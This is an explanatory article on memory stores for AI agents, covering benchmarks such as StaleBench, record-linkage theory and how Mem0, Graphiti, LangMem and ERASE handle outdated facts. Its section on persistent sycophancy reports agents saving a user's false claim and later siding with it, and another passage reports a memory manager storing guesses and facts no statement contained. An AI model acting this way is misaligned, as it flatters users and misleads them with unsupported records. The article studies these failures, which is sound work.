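To choose among the four options, the agent looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option $\mu$ a score:

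$$U(\mu) = \hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past tasks the agent consults, and $n_\mu$ is the number of those that used option $\mu$. The average reward $\hat{r}(\mu)$ gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, with a small deduction if the agent had to write guidance. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.

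In Wang and colleagues' constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Two of the ten past tasks used warnings, and their average success was 0.85. Subtracting a penalty of 0.20 and adding an exploration bonus of 0.54 gives warnings a score of 1.19. The next-highest option, a broader plan, scores 0.84, so the agent studies past failures and writes three warnings: hold the egg before heating it, heat it before putting it on the table, and don't search the cupboards for the microwave. It follows them, saves the successful run and discards the warnings.

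The researchers tested Anti-Persistence with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks). After ten rounds of training tasks, it averaged 59.9% success across the nine model-benchmark combinations. Storing only episodes gave 53.5%, storing both episodes and lessons gave 49.3%, and storing only lessons gave 49.0%.

Anti-Persistence had the best score in seven of the nine combinations. The two exceptions both used Gemma 4 31B. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, which stores an agent's written reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On ScienceWorld, storing both episodes and lessons scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

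A more direct test kept the method the same but saved the guidance for later tasks. This lowered success rates in all four settings tested, though the size of the drop varied greatly with the model. Llama 4 Scout fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld, while Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

Writing new guidance each time didn't require more model calls overall. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for storing only episodes. But the method doesn't fully prevent errors from carrying over, because bad temporary guidance can lead to a bad episode, which the agent may use to write its next guidance.

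### The case for keeping lessons

An agent that discards every lesson also has to work out the useful ones again. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that lessons can be more useful than raw records when an agent faces a different kind of task. They tested a coding agent on six programming benchmarks, giving it memories from other benchmarks. The agent solved 52.3% of the 491 tasks without memory, 53.4% with raw records and 56.0% with lessons.

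Most of the useful lessons were about ways of working, such as inspecting the code first and testing a change before submitting it. Raw records contained commands that didn't always suit the new task, and in one case an agent caused an error by copying them. Raw records still gave the best score on two of the six benchmarks. Memories of how to check work also sometimes did harm, when agents relied on superficial checks and missed the task's requirements.

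*Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) describes a trade-off between storing episodes, which preserve what happened, and storing lessons, which are easier to apply elsewhere. In its experiments, adding lessons to episodes improved results in biology, chemistry and physics when the memory was used to train the model. Memory helped less when the model only received it as context.

Lessons sometimes worked better than records in Zhang and colleagues' tests too. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with lessons from ACE and at most 70% with records of past runs. Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% with a version of ACE that had access to correct answers, and 73% with the best set of records.

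Lessons also take up less space than raw records. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, and 1,200 about 733,000. They accept that raw histories can't grow forever and that agents will eventually have to compress them somehow. Retrieval postpones the problem, since Wang and colleagues' agent normally reads only about five episodes per task, however many it has stored. Raising the limit from five to ten lowered success from 96.0% to 91.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld.

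The results for and against lessons are more compatible than they seem. Kim and colleagues' lessons each came from one task and were never rewritten by a model, whereas much of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' puzzles came from repeated editing. An agent could therefore write a lesson once, keep the episodes it came from, and check the lesson against them before reusing it.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, having GPT-5.5 check each new lesson before it was saved also helped, raising success on WebShop with a lesson-only store from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

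Storing lessons beside their episodes isn't enough either. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, it did worse than storing episodes alone in seven of nine combinations. Both exceptions came from Gemma 4 31B, which also scored highest of the three models when tested without memory. A stronger model may write better lessons or be better at ignoring bad ones.

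## Recognising that a new statement updates an old one

Before a store can overwrite or invalidate an old fact, it has to identify which fact a new statement updates. Suppose an agent stores a sentence about a professional cyclist's team, "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe", and later stores "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user then asks which team Sagan rides for now. Both sentences match the question about equally well, because each names Sagan and a team, and the question can't include the team name the user is asking for.

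If the store does not detect that the second sentence is a new version of the first, it will keep both, as the Lagos store kept two time zones.

### How often the old version comes first

The Sagan example comes from *StaleBench*, a benchmark that S M Mahbub Murshed released in November 2026. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database, through an older dataset that lists the years from 2010 to 2020 in which each fact held. Murshed kept the 892 facts that had exactly one value in each year and changed at least once. They cover subjects such as sports teams, employers and political offices. Murshed used 424 to tune the methods and the other 468 for the test.

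The 468 test facts produce 995 statements, which enter the store in chronological order. The benchmark then asks one question about the current value of each fact. Plain semantic retrieval ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%. That is close to the even split that random choice would give, since 423 of the facts have exactly two versions. For the 45 facts with more versions, it ranked the current one first only 28.9% of the time.

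A simple repair is to take the two best matches and put the one with the later date first. This raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first to 92.5%, but only to 53.3% for facts with three or more versions, since the two best matches may both be old. It also leaves the outdated statement in the results, which matters a great deal.

### Five rules for matching statements

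The alternative is to keep one entry per fact. When a statement arrives, a matching rule decides whether it concerns a fact already in the store. If so, the new statement overwrites the old one, and otherwise the store adds it. Murshed compared five rules:

- **Similarity threshold.** The new statement replaces the most similar stored one if their cosine similarity is high enough. Tuning set the threshold at 0.60.
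- **Exact name.** The store has a list of the people and organisations that the facts are about. It looks for one of these names, spelled out in full, in the new statement.
- **Fuzzy name.** The store has the same list but accepts names that are only partly alike.
- **Names and aliases.** The store also has a table of the short forms that the test uses for each name.
- **Oracle.** The benchmark gives the store the right answer to every matching decision, to show how well perfect matching would do.

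Fuzzy matching scores the similarity of two names by dividing the number of three-character groups they share by the number that appear in either name. "Ebrard" contains four groups (ebr, bra, rar and ard). "Marcelo Ebrard", the full name of a Mexican politician, contains twelve if the space counts as a character, including those four. Their similarity is 4/12, or about 0.33, while most unrelated names would score close to zero.

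In the first version of the test, every statement gives the full name. In the second, only the first statement about each fact must give the full name, and later ones use a short form if the name has one, such as "M. Ebrard", or "Los Angeles" for the Los Angeles Rams. The scores are the share of questions for which the search ranked the current version of the fact first.

| Matching rule | Full names | Short forms |
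|---|---|---|
| None (keep everything) | 0.464 | 0.111 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.859 | 0.513 |
| Exact name | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Fuzzy name | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| Names and aliases | 0.972 | 0.776 |
| Oracle | 0.979 | 0.827 |

Matching on the exact name works almost as well as perfect matching when statements use full names, but hardly better than no matching when they use short forms. The rule files the first statement under "Marcelo Ebrard" but can't place "Ebrard now occupies the office of...", so it adds that as a separate entry. The search tends to rank the oldest statement first because it shares the full name with the question, so plain retrieval falls to 0.111, far below what guessing would give.

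The oracle also performs worse, although it makes no matching mistakes. Its store holds only current statements, but some of them now contain only the short form of a name, and the search fails to connect them with a question that uses the full name. For 17.3% of the questions, the search ranks a statement about something else first.

The exact-name scores probably overstate how well the rule works for another reason. The 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects, so the name alone is almost enough to identify which fact a statement is about. An ordinary store might hold Sagan's team, home town and birthday, and a rule that matched only the name would let his birthday overwrite his team.

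### Matching the question as well

In all of these tests, the store matches names when it writes but answers questions by ordinary similarity search. Murshed also tried matching the name in the question. For a question about Marcelo Ebrard, the store finds his name in its list and returns the newest entry filed under it. Fuzzy matching during both writing and answering raised the short-form score from 0.714 to 0.831. A statement about something else came first for 4.7% of questions, down from 16.7%.

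Fuzzy matching scored 0.831, about the same as the oracle's 0.827. It can match the oracle because the oracle still relies on ordinary search to answer. With the table of aliases on both sides, the score rose to 0.912.

The test makes this step fairly easy, though. Every question gives the full name, so the store never has to resolve a pronoun, as it would for "Who does he ride for now?" The store's list of names also contains exactly the subjects of the questions. When Murshed enlarged the list from 468 names to 2,995, fuzzy matching on both sides fell from level with the oracle to 19.7 points behind it. Fuzzy matching at writing alone did worse, falling 28.6 points behind the oracle.

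### What the test sentences leave out

The statements all came from templates, and a program shortened the full names to make the short forms. People also use nicknames, pronouns and misspellings, so Murshed ran another version with 1,176 alternative names from Wikidata and Wikipedia, which covered 58% of the subjects. One of them is "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. Fuzzy matching can't connect the two names because they share no three-character sequence.

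In that version, fuzzy matching for both writing and questions scored 0.780. The alias table scored 0.812 when the store used it only for writing, a difference small enough to be chance, and 0.985 when the store used it for questions too. Matching the question therefore still helps, but the store needs a good list of names, and Murshed's table contained every alias that the test used.

*StaleBench* contains neither explicit retractions, such as "I was wrong, Sagan never signed for them," nor ambiguous hints of a change, such as "Sagan has been training with TotalEnergies." Every old value in it was once true, so the results apply to stale entries and are weak evidence of how well a store would recognise the correction of a false one.

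Many facts can also have several values at once, as when someone holds two jobs, so a new statement doesn't always replace an old one about the same fact. A rule that only checks whether two statements concern the same fact can't determine whether the new one is a replacement. Murshed tested this with a larger set of 2,904 facts, most of which had more than one value at some point. Even with perfect matching, a store with one entry per fact returned only 89.0% of the values that were still valid, while a store that kept everything and gave extra weight to recent statements returned 94.0%.

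### Similarity scores and language models as judges

Similarity thresholds are also limited because a high score suggests that two statements are related but doesn't show whether the second repeats the first or changes it. In Yadav's test of 98 pairs of statements, pairs in which the second contradicted the first had an average similarity of 0.812, while pairs in which it restated the first averaged 0.800. Changing "the service runs on port 8000" to "port 8080" alters one number, whereas a paraphrase may alter most of the words. A store that discards near-duplicates to save space could therefore discard an update.

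Murshed tested whether a language model could recognise updates. GLM-4.6 was given each new statement along with the four most similar stored ones, and asked which of them, if any, concerned the same fact. It scored 0.846 with full names and 0.459 with short forms, worse than the similarity threshold in both cases.

When the store already held the fact, the search included the right entry among its four candidates 97.0% of the time with full names and 86.1% with short forms. The problem was that the model matched statements to existing entries too rarely, and with short forms it left 52.4% of the facts scattered over several entries. But Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, and the model had no list of names to work from, so a better-equipped model could well do better.

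*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a system that considers replacing an old statement only if its similarity to the new one is at least 0.85 and a simple detector finds signs of a contradiction. A language model then answers three differently worded prompts, one of which looks for ways in which both statements could be true. At least two of the three answers must favour replacement. The researchers have yet to measure how well this works on a large store. The similarity threshold may be too strict, since Yadav's contradictions averaged only 0.812, although different embedding models can give quite different scores.

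### Old and new versions in the same context

A store could keep both statements, without matching the new one to the old one when it is written, and let the model that answers choose between them. *StaleBench* tests this by comparing two policies that match names in the question and return the newest statement first. One also matches statements when they are written and removes old versions, while the other keeps everything. Both policies return the same first result for all 468 questions, so any difference in the answers must come from the other four results.

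Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.983 with the old versions removed and 0.327 with them left in the context. GLM-4.6 scored 0.979 and 0.684. These tests used full names throughout. Without any context, Qwen2.5-14B scored only 0.088 and GLM-4.6 only 0.244, so their answers depended heavily on the store.

Many of Qwen's errors came from the order of the statements. With only the current statement in its context, it scored 0.991. Adding one outdated statement before the current one lowered the score to 0.850, while adding it after lowered the score to 0.314. The model tended to give whichever value came last. GLM-4.6 was less sensitive to order, scoring 0.637 with the outdated statement first and 0.592 with it last, but one outdated statement still lowered its accuracy by more than a third.

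This undermines a simple fix, which is to rank the newer of two matches first. The fix doubled the share of questions for which the search put the current version first, but it also moved old statements closer to the question at the end of the prompt. Qwen's score fell from 0.558 with plain retrieval to 0.329, then rose to 0.703 when Murshed reversed the order of the results.

An outdated statement can lower accuracy even when the number of statements stays the same. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, always including the current one. In one condition the other three were unrelated to the question, and in the other an outdated statement replaced one of them. Across 74 questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer gave the outdated value.

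These results may exaggerate the problem, because the questions came from FactConsolidation, where the later statement contradicts a true one. A model may have answered that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, not Thomas Kyd as the update said, because it already knew the real answer. This objection applies less to *StaleBench*, since its old and new values were each true at some time and the models could seldom answer without the store.

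### Why a model picks the old value

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal state of models that made this mistake. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to that state, to identify the current value. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% and 82.2%, respectively. With randomly reassigned labels, the figure was 3.2% to 6.4%. The current value was therefore still available inside the model when it gave the wrong answer.

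The cause seems to lie in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. Guo and colleagues measured the share that goes to old values:

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ is the total attention on all the old values and $A_{\text{current}}$ is the attention on the current one. If three old teams and one current team receive equal attention, $\rho_{\text{old}}$ is 3/4. In the researchers' simplified one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention, so it would name an old team three times out of four even though no team receives more attention than another. In Qwen, the average share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most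 of the errors.

Stronger models handle simple updates well. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Long operational logs are harder. Guo and colleagues gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between the slots of a warehouse, and asked what was where at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's answers hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly, which shows the value of a store that already holds the current state. Working through such a log is much harder than choosing between two teams, so these results don't show how often the models would get Sagan's team wrong.

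### When dates help

Showing the dates almost removes the problem in *StaleBench*. When each statement in the context came with its year, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.983 with or without the old versions present. GLM-4.6 scored 0.972 without the old versions and 0.957 with them. If the dates are right, including them in the prompt adds almost no overhead, and the store does not have to match new statements to old ones when it writes them.

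Stating the order isn't always enough. Poikarayil and colleagues numbered their statements and told the models that higher-numbered statements were newer, but Qwen2.5-7B still got more than half of the questions wrong. It is a smaller model, and the updates often contradicted what it already knew. A year may also be a clearer signal than a position in a list. The two studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

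Some stores do not provide a useful date. The versions of Mem0 that Murshed tested, for example, return when the software created or changed an entry, but not when the fact became true. A date can also be wrong. If a company imports ten years of customer records in one afternoon, every address may carry the date of the import.

Murshed tested the effect of unreliable dates by shuffling them among the statements. The score for ranking the newer of the two best matches first fell from 0.925 to 0.484. Overwriting by exact name still scored 0.972, because it ignores dates and keeps whichever statement arrived last. When Murshed shuffled the order of arrival instead, overwriting fell to 0.472 and ranking by date stayed at 0.925.

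Old reports that arrive late are probably a more common problem. Suppose a customer moves from Leeds to Bristol, and a month later someone forwards an old invoice with the Leeds address. An overwriting store replaces Bristol with Leeds. When Murshed made the newest statement arrive before the previous one for a tenth of the facts, the score for exact-name overwriting fell from 0.972 to 0.875. With a quarter of the facts, it fell to 0.729. The model then receives only the outdated statement, with no sign of a conflict. Overwriting only when the new statement has a later date kept the score at 0.972, but that rule fails when the dates are wrong.

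A link from each entry to its source gives the agent another way to check whether the entry is out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory that a system wrote from an archived record on day 31. A newer record replaced that source on day 68. On day 79 the memory is unchanged and its link to the first record is still correct, but the current record no longer supports it. One request to the archive would reveal this, provided the agent makes it and the archive records which document replaced which.

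### Record linkage

Statisticians faced the same matching problem long before language models, when they had to decide whether two records in different files described the same person. Fellegi and Sunter gave the standard theory in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). One use they had in mind was updating a master file from incoming records.

Their method compares two records one feature at a time. For each feature, let $m$ be the chance that it agrees when the records really match, and $u$ the chance that it agrees when they don't. Agreement then adds a weight of

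$$w = \log_2 \frac{m}{u}$$

Agreement on a feature gets a large weight if true matches nearly always agree on it and other pairs seldom do. Agreement on a rare surname therefore gets more weight than agreement on a common one. Disagreement has its own weight, usually negative, and a missing feature adds nothing.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record-linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, also includes a starting weight for how likely a match was before any comparison. If $\lambda$ is that probability, the total is

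$$M = \log_2\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_i w_i$$

and the probability of a match is $2^M/(1+2^M)$.

Take a store with "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a new statement about a team change. The figures below are invented.

| What agrees | $m$ | $u$ | $m/u$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.96 | 0.0075 | 128 | 7 |
| Kind of fact (someone's team) | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8 | 3 |
| First name | 0.96 | 0.03 | 32 | 5 |

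Suppose the odds that a stored statement concerns the same fact as the new one start at 1 to 1,024, a weight of −10. If the new statement is "Sagan now rides for TotalEnergies", the matching surname adds 7, the matching kind of fact adds 3, and the missing first name adds nothing. The total is 0, a probability of 50%. If the statement says "Peter Sagan" instead, the matching first name raises the total to 5 and the probability to 32/33, or about 97%.

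The calculation leaves out the team because an update is expected to change it. Counting that change as evidence against a match would make the store worst at recognising the statements that matter most. Adding the weights also assumes that the features are independent of one another, both among true matches and among other pairs. Fellegi and Sunter thought the method would tolerate some dependence if the records held enough identifying information.

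Fellegi and Sunter also set two cut-offs instead of one. Their method links pairs above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and leaves the rest as possible links for a person to examine. They proved that, for any chosen error rates, ranking pairs by $m/u$ leaves the fewest undecided. For pairs in the middle range, an agent could similarly keep both statements and ask the user, "Has Sagan changed teams?" None of the five rules in *StaleBench* has this option.

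### Splitting one fact and merging two

A system can miss a match and store one fact as two entries, or make a false match and merge two facts into one. Murshed counted both mistakes directly, without running any searches. Each cell gives the result with full names, then with short forms.

| Matching rule | Facts split across entries | Entries that mix facts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 22.6% / 55.3% | 40 / 98 |
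| Exact name | 0.4% / 89.3% | 2 / 3 |
| Fuzzy name | 0.4% / 13.2% | 5 / 35 |
| Names and aliases | 0.4% / 6.6% | 2 / 25 |

When names are shortened, the exact-name rule makes very few false merges because it matches almost nothing. Looser rules split fewer facts but make more false merges, partly because some short forms, such as "Harris", refer to more than one person.

After a split, the store still holds both the old and new versions. The search may return the wrong one, but a better matching rule could still link them later. A false merge under overwriting destroys information. If the store holds one Harris's job and the agent reads about a different Harris's new job, the agent may replace the first job with the second. The store then has no record that there were two facts, and no improvement to the search can recover the first. The agent would need the original source, or would have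 to hear the fact again.

With the similarity threshold, the store often overwrote an entry about a different fact, even with full names. This happened in 73 of 482 overwrites, and by the end 26 facts had no surviving statement.

Invalidating the old entry instead of overwriting it would have kept those statements. Another safeguard is to merge only the index. *MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps stored records separate from an index of the people, places and other things they mention. The system uses vector similarity to find index entries that may refer to the same person, then uses a language model to check whether they do. If the check confirms a match, the system joins the two index entries and leaves every stored record unchanged. After a wrong merge, a question about one person called Harris could still bring up the records of both, but someone could later separate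 the entries.

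## Replacing, invalidating and deleting entries

After a store matches "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" with its older entry about Bora-Hansgrohe, it still has to handle that older entry. Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and ERASE each do this differently.

### One update in four systems

Older releases of Mem0 use a language model to choose how to handle a new statement. The software finds the stored entries most similar to the statement and passes them to the model, which outputs ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (do nothing). When Murshed tried release 0.1.118 on the two Sagan statements for *StaleBench*, the model added the first and used the second to update it, leaving one entry, which named TotalEnergies.

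Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, stores facts as links in a graph, such as a "plays for" link from Sagan to Bora-Hansgrohe. When a new statement contradicts a link, Graphiti gives the old link an end date, keeps it, and adds a new one. Each link has four dates, according to *ElephantBroker* (2026), which compares Zep with another memory system. Say Mina moved from Leeds to Bristol on 10 May, but the user mentioned it only on 2 June:

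| Link | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina lives in Leeds | 1 March | 10 May | 3 March | 2 June |
| Mina lives in Bristol | 10 May | | 2 June | |

The "true" dates describe the world, and the other two describe the store. The first pair can be used to answer questions about the past, such as where a user lived in February (an example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, 2026). The second pair shows that the agent sent flowers to Leeds on 20 May, ten days after Mina had left, because the store didn't hold the new address until 2 June.

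LangMem, a library from the company LangChain, also gives a model the new statement and similar stored entries. The model outputs entries to insert and changes to existing ones. Deletion is off by default. In the Sagan case, LangMem would change the team in the old entry to TotalEnergies and might also insert the new statement as a separate entry.

ERASE, a 2025 method by Belinda Li and colleagues, retrieves the five stored facts nearest to the new statement. A model keeps, rewrites or deletes each one, and the system then adds the new statement. The model might rewrite the Bora-Hansgrohe entry in the past tense or delete it. The other four facts may be about different cyclists, and the model should leave those unchanged.

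### The test on 150 facts

Murshed ran all four systems on 150 facts from the benchmark. These produced 329 statements, 179 of which replaced an earlier value. Qwen2.5-14B managed each store, and Murshed repeated the runs with GLM-4.6, a larger model. Qwen2.5-14B then answered one question per fact from the five entries the search ranked highest, without seeing any dates.

| System | Current value ranked first | Correct answers | Correct answers, short names |
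|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 0.480 | 0.627 | 0.580 |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 0.573 | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| Graphiti, default search | 0.347 | 0.593 | 0.433 |
| Graphiti, valid links first | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.773 |
| LangMem, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.773 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| LangMem, GLM-4.6 | 0.147 | 0.613 | 0.413 |
| ERASE, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| ERASE, GLM-4.6 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.813 |
| Keep everything | 0.460 | 0.573 | 0.427 |
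| Fuzzy name matching | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.920 |

The last row shows the simple method from the previous section, which matches names in both statements and questions and uses no language model to manage the store. Unlike the four systems, it had a list of exactly the names it would need.

The test has only 150 questions, so a score near one half has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. Murshed also had to rebuild ERASE from its paper because there was no packaged release, and the original might behave differently.

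### Mem0: updates that left the old text

Release 2.0.11 of Mem0 only adds entries, a change its developers announced in April 2026. Qin and Lu describe release 1.0.1 as still choosing between adding, updating and deleting, so the change came after that release. Release 2.0.11 turned the 329 statements into 857 entries because it often splits one statement into several.

Release 0.1.118 did make that choice, with 269 additions, 149 updates and 31 deletions. But in many of the updates, Mem0 attached the new statement's label to an entry without changing its text, which still gave the old value. For 84 of the 150 questions, the search returned at least one entry that Mem0 had marked as updated but whose text was still outdated. When Murshed scored the results by their labels, the release appeared to rank the current value first 91.3% of the time. The figure was 57.3% when the results were scored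 by the entries' text.

The larger model, GLM-4.6, fixed that problem, but only with a different prompt. Mem0's standard prompt is for extracting facts about the user, and GLM-4.6 followed it so literally that it extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, which were about cyclists, politicians and other third parties. With a prompt that allowed facts about anyone, GLM-4.6 rewrote the text properly, and its share of correct answers was 0.807, compared with 0.673 for Qwen2.5-14B using the same prompt.

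An add-only store can also work well if outdated entries are filtered out at search time. Murshed took the entries that each release had returned, matched the names in them to the name in the question, and kept only the newest entry for each name. The share of correct answers rose from 0.720 to 0.900 for the old release and from 0.627 to 0.993 for the new one. The test favors this method because the newest statement is always the current one. Keeping the oldest entry instead gave 0.353 for the old release and 0.007 for the new one, which shows how much outdated material the old release had removed.

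### Graphiti: end dates that the search ignored

Graphiti handled the writing well, invalidating 157 links, close to the 179 replacements in the data. But its default search returns both valid and invalid links, and it placed an invalid link above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. As a result, it ranked the current value first only 34.7% of the time, less often than a store that made no updates.

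When Murshed moved the valid links to the top of the same search results, the score rose to 0.833. Using GLM-4.6 to manage the store made almost no difference, because the search discarded that model's decisions too. The scores with GLM-4.6 were 0.347 by default and 0.860 with valid links first.

These results are for version 0.29.2, which already includes a filter for valid links. A developer has to turn it on.

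Graphiti also missed some contradictions because of short names. It sometimes treated "Ebrard" as a new person instead of linking the name to Marcelo Ebrard, so it made only 137 invalidations.

### LangMem: entries that became biographies

With Qwen2.5-14B, LangMem made 375 updates and 327 insertions. It usually replaced the old values, but it also stored guesses that were not in any statement, for example that the user was probably interested in cycling.

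GLM-4.6 combined the statements into career histories. An entry about a motorcycle racer listed each team with its years, from Honda in 2000 to Petronas Yamaha in 2021. Such an entry contains the current value and several old ones, so the answering model has to work out which one answers the question. The share of correct answers fell from 0.833 to 0.613.

Part of that fall comes from the design of the test. The benchmark's facts end in 2020, but a quarter of the top-ranked entries mentioned later years because GLM-4.6 had added facts from its training. Sagan's entry, for example, listed his years at TotalEnergies, which were not in the statements used in this run. A factually correct answer could therefore count as wrong. The additions are still a problem for anyone correcting the store, because the user's data contains no source to check them against.

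A career history could be exactly what a user wants for a question about the past. The test included only questions about the present.

### ERASE: deleting the neighbours

ERASE had the best results of the four. With GLM-4.6, it ranked the current value first for 95.3% of the facts and led to correct answers for 98.0%. It needed one model call per statement, compared with nearly four for Graphiti.

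Qwen2.5-14B was worse than GLM-4.6 at preserving neighbouring entries. It made 147 deletions and 88 rewrites, and some of the deletions removed facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. For 20 of the 150 facts, the search then found neither the old nor the new version, compared with two facts for GLM-4.6.

ERASE can repair only the entries it retrieves. If a new statement uses "Ebrard" and the stored entry uses "Marcelo Ebrard", the stored entry may not be among the five nearest entries retrieved, in which case the model doesn't evaluate it. With short names, the score for GLM-4.6 fell from 0.953 to 0.713.

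### When a user takes a claim back

The statements in *StaleBench* are plain and correct, but a user may also say something wrong, have the assistant agree, and regret it later. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, a benchmark first posted in July 2026, Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when an agent saves such a claim. They call this persistent sycophancy, where sycophancy means going along with a user who is wrong.

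In one example, a user insists that it is never right to throw things away and describes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records that the user prefers this method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent recommends cataloguing every item.

The benchmark has 1,600 tasks of this kind, which Mao and colleagues ran with sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each task starts with a five-turn conversation. The researchers then clear everything except the agent's saved notes and ask three new questions. The failure rate averages four measures, such as how often an answer sides with the claim or treats it as fact. It was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway, but the gap was still 28.4 points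 between runs of the same task in which the agent did and didn't save the claim.

The researchers tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the failure rates after two turns of correction, for questions on the same subject as the claim:

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
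| The agent is to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Taking the claim back helped a little, and asking for a change to the note helped about twice as much. Distrusting every note worked best, but it also makes the agent distrust correct notes, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much that harms the user.

About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of editing, yet the failure rate across all tasks in Hermes-Agent fell from 35.3% without correction to 29.9%. Runs that saved nothing failed 30.0% of the time, so saved claims had accounted for about 5.3 points. Removing a quarter of the claims and leaving the others unchanged would have lowered the rate only to about 34%. The remaining claims must therefore have lost most of their influence, perhaps because the agent had reworded them or added that the user no longer held the view.

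A strong instruction not to save the claim, given before the agent could do so, worked as well as the two turns of editing. It lowered the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. A weaker warning had much less effect. But someone would have to know in advance which claims the agent shouldn't save, whereas a user can ask for an edit after noticing the mistake.

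### A request to forget that became a memory

A request can also reach the store and do the opposite of what the user wanted. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reglos* that when a user wrote "please forget that I take sertraline", an early version of their personal memory agent saved the medicine as an especially important memory. The model that extracted facts had misread the message as a request to remember.

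That version failed all nine development questions about things the user had asked it to forget. The developers changed the system so that a request to forget retires the matching facts and leaves a tombstone, a record of the request. The system puts the tombstone at the start of the context, with a rule against relying on anything it lists. The new version got eight of the nine questions right, and twelve of fourteen in a separate set.

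After further changes, Reglos answered 78.1% of the forgetting questions correctly in the test set of PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of personal preferences. MemOS, the next best system in the comparison, scored 61.3%, and Mem0 scored 11.8%. The correct choice in these questions is a generic reply that doesn't use the fact to be forgotten, so a system can answer correctly even if the fact is still in its memory.

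Reglos never rewrites or removes a fact's text when it processes a request to forget, and the request itself names the medicine. This makes sense for someone who no longer wants advice based on an old prescription, but they would have to use the app's separate delete function if they wanted the information erased.

### How SAMI finds what to change

SAMI is a social agent at Georgia Tech that reads students' introductions and suggests classmates with similar interests. It has run for ten semesters in an online master's programme and served more than 11,000 users. Users often asked SAMI to change what it had stored about them. In *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) sorted 32 reported problems by cause and built a way for SAMI to act on such requests.

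Suppose a student writes, "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul", and SAMI records Seoul as the student's current home. The student objects. SAMI then works through these steps:

1. It picks out the details in the complaint, here the two cities.
2. It compares the complaint with a self-model, a written list of the tasks SAMI performs, with the inputs, outputs and method of each. The closest match is the task of extracting details from posts. If nothing is close enough, SAMI stops.
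3. It retrieves the student's stored data and original post, and a language model classifies the problem. The detail may be invented, missing or misread, or the student's circumstances may have changed.
4. It looks up the revision procedure for that task and changes the entry to Atlanta.
5. It explains the change to the student.

In an example from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a student can read which step went wrong and that SAMI has replaced "Seoul" with "Atlanta". This explanation lets the student tell whether the correction reached the memory store, unlike an ordinary chatbot apology.

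The researchers tested the design on 20 cases made from real student data, with errors added where needed. SAMI changed the stored data correctly in 18 cases, and in 15 of those it also identified the right task and type of problem. Most of the failures came from very short complaints, such as "It's ML for Trading". When the researchers wrote fuller complaints, all 20 cases succeeded.

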